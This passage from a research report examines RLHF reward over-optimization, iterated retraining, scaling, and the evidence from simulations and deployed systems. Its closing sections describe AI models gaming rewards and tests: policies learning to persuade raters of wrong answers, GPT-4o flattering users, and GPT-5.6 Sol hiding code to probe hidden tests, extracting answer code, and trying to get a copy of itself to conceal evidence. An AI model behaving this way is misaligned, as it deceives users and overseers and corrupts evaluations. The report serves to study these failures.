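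This comparison is the study's best evidence that newer answers make better training data. It is weaker evidence for the weekly loop, because a third of the mixed data came from rejection sampling, which needs no RLHF policy. A run that replaced the online comparisons with more rejection-sampling ones would have shown how much the online data added. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts, because the researchers drew some of each policy's prompts from its own set of comparisons.

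Changes in the raters may also explain some of the gain. Anthropic collected the online data last, when its crowdworkers had probably improved, and matching the number of comparisons doesn't remove this problem. The mixed run may have had more careful labels. Its PM may also have been better at predicting the judgments of the people who compared the final models, because they were more like the people who had labeled its newest data. Bai and colleagues also mention that experienced raters may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations because they were discouraged from repeating themselves, which could have had the opposite effect.

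The experiment measured the quality of the policies, so it doesn't show whether the newer PM was a more trustworthy reward. The best evidence on that is the comparison between predicted and actual Elo scores, where the final PM still overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the policies trained against it.

### What the new comparisons could not correct

None of the 22,000 online comparisons came from red-teaming, so they gave the preference models no new information about good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues checked the online policy by testing whether it gave a higher average log-probability per token to the better answer in held-out comparisons. This measure did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons during training. They suspect the reason was the large share of helpfulness prompts, which they had increased to reduce evasive answers.

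Fresh comparisons also can't correct errors that raters fail to notice. The best online model wrote the mistaken history of the word "gaol" after all five weeks of new feedback. If raters keep choosing answers with dead web links, each round adds more comparisons that reward such links, and a policy trained on those comparisons will write more of them.

A comparison with professional writers also suggested that problems remained. Anthropic hired writers to compose nearly ideal conversations, then had its online models generate 17 answers to each of the same prompts and again used the one with the median PM score. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness to the writers 56 percent of the time, and the one trained only for helpfulness 51 percent of the time. This ranking contradicts Anthropic's other tests, in which crowdworkers judging helpfulness preferred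 the helpfulness-only model.

The final PM typically scored the models' answers above the writers' answers, which Bai and colleagues say "may largely reflect overfitting" of the policies to the PM. They also thought many of the writers' requests were easy. The result therefore shows that raters liked the online models on easy requests, but not whether the PM still overrated those models after five rounds.

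### What repetition should gain in theory

Gao and colleagues used their formula for true reward, R(d) = d × (α − β log d), to estimate what repeated rounds should achieve. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, α governs the early gain, and β governs the damage from over-optimization. Suppose that a developer splits the distance d into k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one. If every step follows the same formula, the total is:

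k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

The developer gains β × d × log k over one long run. The table uses the report's earlier illustrative reward model, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3.

| Total distance (nats) | One round | Two rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 0.82 | 1.38 | 2.13 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 3.57 |

At 55 nats, a single round has lost all its gains, while five rounds have reached more than four times the best result from one round. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce the part of the error that behaves like random noise in the score. All of the benefit comes from undoing the damage that appears when answers become unfamiliar to the reward model.

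The estimate depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances adding up. It can't hold for many rounds, since β × d × log k grows without limit as k increases. Gao and colleagues expect their formula to fail when each step becomes very short, and they leave testing these assumptions to later research.

The formula is also difficult to apply to Anthropic's loop because it describes one policy that continues training through every round, with a new reward model each time. Anthropic trained a new policy from the original starting point each week, so the distances from different rounds cannot be added together.

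### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the loop directly. They replaced the human raters with a fixed 7-billion-parameter gold model, the same one Coste and colleagues used, and used instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The policy had about 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained a policy for 6,000 PPO steps, checking its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, which matters because individual runs varied a good deal. Running all four rounds once took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, plus 18 hours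 for the gold model to score the results.

Wolf and colleagues varied three choices about what to carry over from one round of RLHF to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far gave the highest true reward |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model, the mean or minimum score of all reward models, or one model with their averaged weights | Small differences with 70-million-parameter reward models |
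| Starting point for the policy | Last round's policy, a blend, or the original policy | The original policy was the most robust |

Over-optimization declined over successive rounds. When the researchers kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at high divergences, however the researchers combined the comparisons.

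The gains shrank with each round and began to level off after three. This doesn't fit the estimate with constant α and β, which gives every extra round the same maximum gain if each round stops at its peak. Every design still showed some over-optimization after four rounds.

Restarting the policy helped because an over-optimized policy was hard to repair. When the researchers continued from the last round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with a narrow range of answers. The blend, which averages the last policy's weights with its starting weights, improved steadily but could not repair the worst runs. Anthropic's decision to start from scratch each week was therefore probably a good one, although it discards progress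 when the policy has not over-optimized.

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, but part of the advantage may have come from having enough data. Fourth-round reward models were trained on 4,000 comparisons when all were kept and 1,000 when only the newest were used, and Gao and colleagues had found reward models barely better than chance below about 2,000. However, the configurations that held the dataset at 1,000 comparisons also beat the first round. This agrees with Anthropic's equal-size experiment, and here the raters could not have improved, because the same gold model labeled every round.

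The ranking of some designs changed when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. With the larger models, policies trained on the mean or minimum score of all the reward models came close to those trained with all the comparisons. The blended starting point also improved. Anthropic's models were up to several hundred times larger than these, so the ranking may change again at that scale.

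Wolf and colleagues also checked whether the reward models agreed with the gold model beyond the average score. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean zero and variance one, then measured the difference between the two distributions. The difference shrank as the policy approached the answers in the newest comparisons and grew again as the policy moved past them. Each new reward model was thus most reliable near where the previous policy had stopped. This measure can miss disagreements, because two models could produce identical distributions of scores while giving the high scores to different answers.

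Like other simulations with a gold model, this one can't include biases that raters share or errors they overlook. It supports Bai and colleagues' claim that new comparisons reduce errors on unfamiliar answers, but gives reason to doubt their suggestion that continuing the loop indefinitely would keep improving the policies.

### Whether retraining settles down

A separate field, performative prediction, studies the repeated retraining of models whose predictions change their later training data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would produce the same model. Wolf and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF, where a reward model determines the policy, and the policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model. A stable reward model would not be over-optimized, because it would already be the best fit to its own policy's answers.

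A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), sets out the standard theorem. Retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere with a curvature of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. (This β is unrelated to the one in the over-optimization formula.)
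- The data move by at most ε for each unit of change in the model, and ε is less than γ/β.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a model predicts one number, and the average outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous prediction. Retraining with squared error sets each new prediction to that average. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Starting from a prediction of 0, if ε is 0.5, the next predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they approach 2. With the same start and an ε of 1.5, they are 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and they keep growing.

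Wolf and colleagues doubt that RLHF meets the condition on ε, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds. Neural reward models don't meet the convexity condition. According to the survey, retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. The loop may still converge, though, and in the simulation the gap shrank.

Newer theorems need weaker conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences its data, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and that the training is suitably normalized or regularized. In RLHF, that part might be the raters' opinion of a given answer, but the guarantees for trained parameters assume squared loss, which Anthropic didn't use. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026)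 discusses earlier work showing that learners who deploy a mixture of models can reach stability no matter how strongly the data respond. Anthropic also deployed several snapshots, which looks somewhat similar, but it chose them for variety and to check progress, and nothing in the study suggests that it followed the procedure in the proof.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) studies generative models that train directly on outputs people have picked. It proves that retraining converges quickly if more than (K − 1)/K of the data come from a fixed reference model, where people pick one output from every K. That means more than half the data with pairs and more than three quarters with groups of four. This setting has no preference model, so the numbers don't carry over to Anthropic's loop, but in both this result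 and the simulation, old data help keep the process steady.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the simple case, the predictions settle at 2 even though the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model is only 1. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a loop could settle on a PM that predicts their choices perfectly and a policy that gives confident, wrong answers.

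### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make a reward model's errors worse. They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then learns from the policy's answers. A policy that accounted for future retraining would avoid overrated answers, because their scores will drop at the next retraining. PPO optimizes only for the current scores, so it pushes the policy toward overrated answers until then. The new training data then consist mostly of those answers, and the reward model may keep the same blind spots after retraining.

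Their mathematics adds a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, the correction for an answer is:

−(predicted reward − true value) × (size of the reward model's gradient)²

The gradient measures how much training on this answer would change the answer's score. An overrated answer gets a penalty and an underrated one gets a bonus.

In a simulation with a known true value, ordinary retraining first moved the policy towards the best answer and then away from it, while the corrected version reached it. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value, and a larger reward model substantially improved ordinary retraining. The simulated reward model also learned from a buffer of only 50 recent examples, so it could forget earlier corrections. By contrast, Anthropic's largest preference models had 52 billion parameters, and every round of its loop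 kept all the old comparisons. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep old data than to think Anthropic's loop failed in this way.

Gauthier and colleagues also tried their method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a frozen model of the same size in place of human raters. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a separate model judged the corrected policy better than the ordinary one in 440 cases and worse in 256, with the rest tied. This version of the method needs the true preference for every candidate answer, which real raters could not supply. A practical version, which estimates the error from how much an answer's score changed at the last retraining, had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, and reward models limited in this way are the most vulnerable to the failure.

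### Shortening the cycle

A weekly cycle gives a policy a long time to exploit an error before raters see it. *Cooper* (2025) shows how quickly a policy can do this in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on test problems fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent around step 120, while the training reward rose to nearly its maximum. With a reward model that updated alongside the policy, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58 percent. Judging helpfulness is harder, because no program can supply the correct label.

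Fixed reward models have the same weakness in video generation. *CoRe* (2026) reports that a video generator left the range where its reward model was reliable within a few hundred training updates, after which its videos scored uniformly high regardless of quality. The researchers consider methods like that of Wolf and colleagues too slow for video generation because they need new preference labels or several rounds of retraining.

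One faster response is to leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the policy's recent answers, focusing on those that training is reinforcing, and describes any suspicious habits. A judge model checks new answers for these habits, and the system drops the penalty for a habit once the policy stops showing it. This could catch, within a single training run, a policy that opened every answer with "Great question". But the language model has to recognize a habit as a fault, so it may miss the same subtle errors that the raters miss.

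Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that updating the reward alongside the policy reduces the problem of unfamiliar answers, but the two can converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. They also report that models that generate their own reward signals often fail to become reliable judges, and that human preference data are still strictly required.

Outside researchers know little about how AI companies now collect such data, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. It notes that developers call this data "on-policy" when it comes from the current family of models, which is a looser standard than Anthropic followed when it retrained its models weekly. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated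 online feedback can significantly improve a model, and describes a reproducible version of the method. Many new teams skip human comparisons and use feedback from other AI models or reward models that others have trained.

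## Later and larger systems: did scale remove the mismatch?

Besides collecting new feedback, a developer can try to improve a preference model (PM) by making it larger. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger PMs are more robust, and Gao and colleagues later found the same in simulations. These results may mean that the mismatch between the reward and what people want will fade as models grow. But larger reward models may only postpone over-optimization, and larger policies may get better at finding whatever errors remain.

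### The case for optimism

Bai and colleagues were largely hopeful about scale. "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability," they write, and larger models are more capable, learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less of what they knew. Their results fit this view. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse on standard language tests after RLHF, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. RLHF improved the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the tests gave no worked examples, and left them level when the tests gave a few. It also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had first trained on code, and its benefit on TruthfulQA grew with model size.

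Most of this evidence concerns the policy. A real worry at the time was that RLHF would make models less capable. The evidence shows that large models lost little ability, but not that the reward was right. A policy could keep its skills and still learn to invent web addresses because its raters liked seeing them.

Gao and colleagues' formula for true reward gives the hopeful reading better support. A larger reward model lowers β, which sets the damage from over-optimization. In the earlier illustration, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.2 moved the peak of true reward from 7.4 nats to 55. Cutting it to 0.1 would move the peak to about 22,000 nats. Anthropic's policies typically stayed below 100, so over-optimization would in effect be prevented. But no experiment has tested the formula anywhere near that distance, and it covers only the errors that a gold model can detect.

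### The case for caution

One reason for caution is that a learned reward is never exactly right. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a nontrivial reward is impossible to hack only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. A larger PM may come closer to that order, but we can't expect it to match the order exactly after learning from a limited set of noisy choices. Training then pushes the policy toward answers the PM overrates, and a more capable policy has more ways to reach them because it can write more kinds of answer.

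Aouad and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. They cite a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that optimizes an objective over a very large space of outcomes gets a catastrophic result with high probability. Aouad and colleagues' own experiments involved single answers to chat prompts, so they did not test this expectation.

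The disagreement is mostly about whether reward models improve faster than policies learn to exploit them. Making both models larger doesn't change the human raters, so errors that come from the raters will remain at any scale. Bai and colleagues had already found one such error.

### Errors that raters can't see

The assistant's false history of the word "gaol" looked much like the professional writer's true one. Both traced the word through Old French and Medieval Latin to the modern "jail", and both added a remark about present-day use. From such cases, Bai and colleagues conclude that "the model's incentives may no longer be aligned". They advise against relying on human feedback to teach honesty, or for any goal where human judgment is not the best source of information.

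A calculation shows why a larger PM wouldn't help. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong but more confident one. They notice the error with probability d, in which case they always choose the correct answer. When they miss the error, they choose the wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

| Chance that raters notice the error | Share choosing the wrong answer | Score gap a perfect PM would learn for the wrong answer |
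|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 10% | 54% | +0.16 |
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 |

The reward changes sign when raters notice one error in six. If they notice fewer, the comparisons train the PM to prefer the wrong answer, and a larger PM trained on more comparisons would learn that preference more precisely. As a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes that raters can catch, so its remaining errors tend to fall in the lower rows of the table.

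In 2022 many mistakes were still easy to catch. The same paper includes a conversation in which the assistant said that five is greater than seven and defended the claim when a researcher corrected it. Any rater could have penalized that answer, so human feedback could still improve these models a lot. The "gaol" example was an early sign of a problem with later models.

Bai and colleagues also worried that their training made models aligned only "on the surface". After RLHF, their models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but this didn't show that they had become less biased. The models' gender biases still closely followed those of the underlying language models. The researchers also measured average behavior, not the worst case. They call their methods a reasonable approach "at present capability levels" and say they take seriously the concern that the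 methods may stop working as models become more capable, so their optimism was narrower than the phrase "just another capability" suggests.

### Over-optimization measured against model size

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of both the reward model and the policy on a creative-writing task. Their reward models were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and wrote which was better, without scoring either. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

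As in other simulations, a larger model stood in for people. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79 percent of the time. This reference model then labeled the pairs that the smaller judges learned from. In each training step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge chose between them, and an online version of DPO made the chosen story more probable. The researchers saved the policy's stories every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, and computed Elo scores from the reference model's choices.

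Answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately, while thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers also trained the two kinds with different methods, so differences between them may come from the training rather than the reasoning.

Larger answer-only judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average Elo score of a run's five best snapshots was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. The 163-point gap between the smallest and largest judges corresponds to a win rate of about 72 percent for the policy trained with the largest. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

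This supports the hopeful reading, but the judges and the reference model all came from the Qwen3 family, and the judges learned from the reference model's labels. A larger judge may do better partly because it resembles the reference model more closely, which would not make it a better judge of stories.

The effect of policy size depended on the kind of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, larger policies did better, and the 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest average of any run. With a thinking judge of the same size, the largest policy again reached the highest peak, but its quality began to fall much sooner.

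| Policy size (thinking judge, 4 billion parameters) | When quality peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of training |
| 4 billion | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 |

The cautious reading predicts this pattern. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not identify the cause. A larger policy might also change more in each training step and so reach the same point earlier. One could separate the two explanations by comparing the policies at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did this and found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL values that Raychev and colleagues kept are not reliable enough for this comparison.

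The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the judge and the policy grow together, which is the case that matters most to a company. The researchers compared both kinds of judge in eight settings, and the judge and the policy were the same size in only one of them.

A judge's accuracy was again a poor predictor of how well it worked as a reward. Thinking judges agreed with the reference model more often than answer-only judges at every size, yet training against answer-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of the eight settings. The researchers also trained policies against copies of one thinking judge saved at different points in its training. A copy that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than the final copy, which was 82.3 percent accurate.

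Even the reference model's Elo scores could miss an obvious fault. When both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the best answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line. A person who read ten of the stories would have noticed, but the reference model judged them two at a time, so it could not penalize a line for appearing in almost all of them. A different and much larger judge preferred the answer-only stories to those from the other kind of run in just 42 of 80 comparisons, so the advantage of answer-only judges may also depend on the choice of reference model.

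Results from video generation give less support to the idea that reward models keep improving as they get larger. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that a reward model improved greatly between 1 and 8 billion parameters but only slightly between 8 and 14 billion. On videos unlike the training data, the gap between the scores of good and bad videos got worse at 14 billion, possibly because the model had begun to overfit. This fits Anthropic's accuracy formula, in which ten times the data helps about twice as much as ten times the parameters. Larger reward models seem to need more comparisons to benefit from their size.

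### Training a model to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a policy to fool people. A gold model cannot show this, so they had people judge answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with a reward model that had learned either from people's ratings of such arguments or from the general preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in a similar way, by writing two or three simple tests.

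The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students to judge the programs. They allowed three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and paid more for correct judgments. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
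|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, inventing more believable evidence and contradicting themselves less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become careless.

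This would be the "gaol" problem in a more serious form, because training increased the number of errors that people missed. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious flaws. To fit the passages into training, Wen and colleagues had cut them so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. Because the policy couldn't find out which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for being right, training could teach the policy almost nothing except how to persuade.

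Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they found no reward hacking. They say that the missing text entirely explains the original effect, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return, so the change of model or the reasoning step must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that about 30 percent of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

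The human results still show that training a model with rewards for persuasion can make people much worse at judging its answers. They don't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect, and the corrected run suggests that being right may be easier for a policy that is given the facts. The flawed version is closer to situations in which the judge lacks the facts, as Anthropic's raters did with the history of "gaol". Wen and colleagues' human judges also partly lacked the facts, because they had three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read.

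### Rewards from users

The clearest case from a deployed system came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The GPT-4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

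A small change in the weights on reward signals can reverse a policy's behavior. Suppose a flattering reply scores half a point below an honest one on the main signal and one point above it on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it changes the reward by −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1. The policy then learns to flatter, although flattery still scores half a point lower on the main signal.

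OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly missed the problem. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well.

Like OpenAI with GPT-4o, Anthropic checked a reward based on people's choices by asking similar people to choose again, which cannot reveal a preference that they all share. At both companies, people who read the replies with a broader idea of what a good assistant does were the first to notice trouble. GPT-4o was far more capable than Anthropic's 2022 assistants, but that did not protect it from a badly chosen reward.

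The comparison is limited because Anthropic's raters were paid and had instructions, whereas ChatGPT's users were judging replies to their own problems, often personal ones. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the two groups. They accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues had shown the same for paid raters. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, and did not report a controlled test of how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

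### Rewards from automatic tests

Many recent models also train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. This kind of reward doesn't depend on raters with shared biases, and developers can fix any gaps they find in the tests. But a fixed set of tests doesn't improve as the policy does. The hopeful reading of Anthropic's results relies on reward models growing along with policies, so it has little bearing on this case.

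The two kinds of reward can overlap, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. The reward came from a program that the researchers had designed to resemble people's habits, and the model learned to pass simple checks in a way that also worked on people. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the human judge wrote but 27 percent of the full set of tests for the problem, compared with 58 percent for the original model's program.

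A case from June 2026 shows that a capable model can exploit automatic checks. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup, counting as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment or use of strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

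| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The automatic score alone would have made the model seem able to do far longer tasks than it could do without cheating.

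This gap is much larger than the one between Anthropic's predicted and observed Elo scores, but it measures something else, because it comes from a test of a finished model. METR doesn't say which training rewards led to the behavior, and it notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The result therefore doesn't show whether larger PMs are more robust. It is evidence against assuming that more capable models will naturally do what a test is meant to measure, or that a rising score proves progress.

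METR's interpretation of the cheating relates to Bai and colleagues' worry that models might be aligned only on the surface. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because a company that can detect and report cheating would probably also detect something worse. But OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less bad behavior, because they may only have learned to avoid detection.
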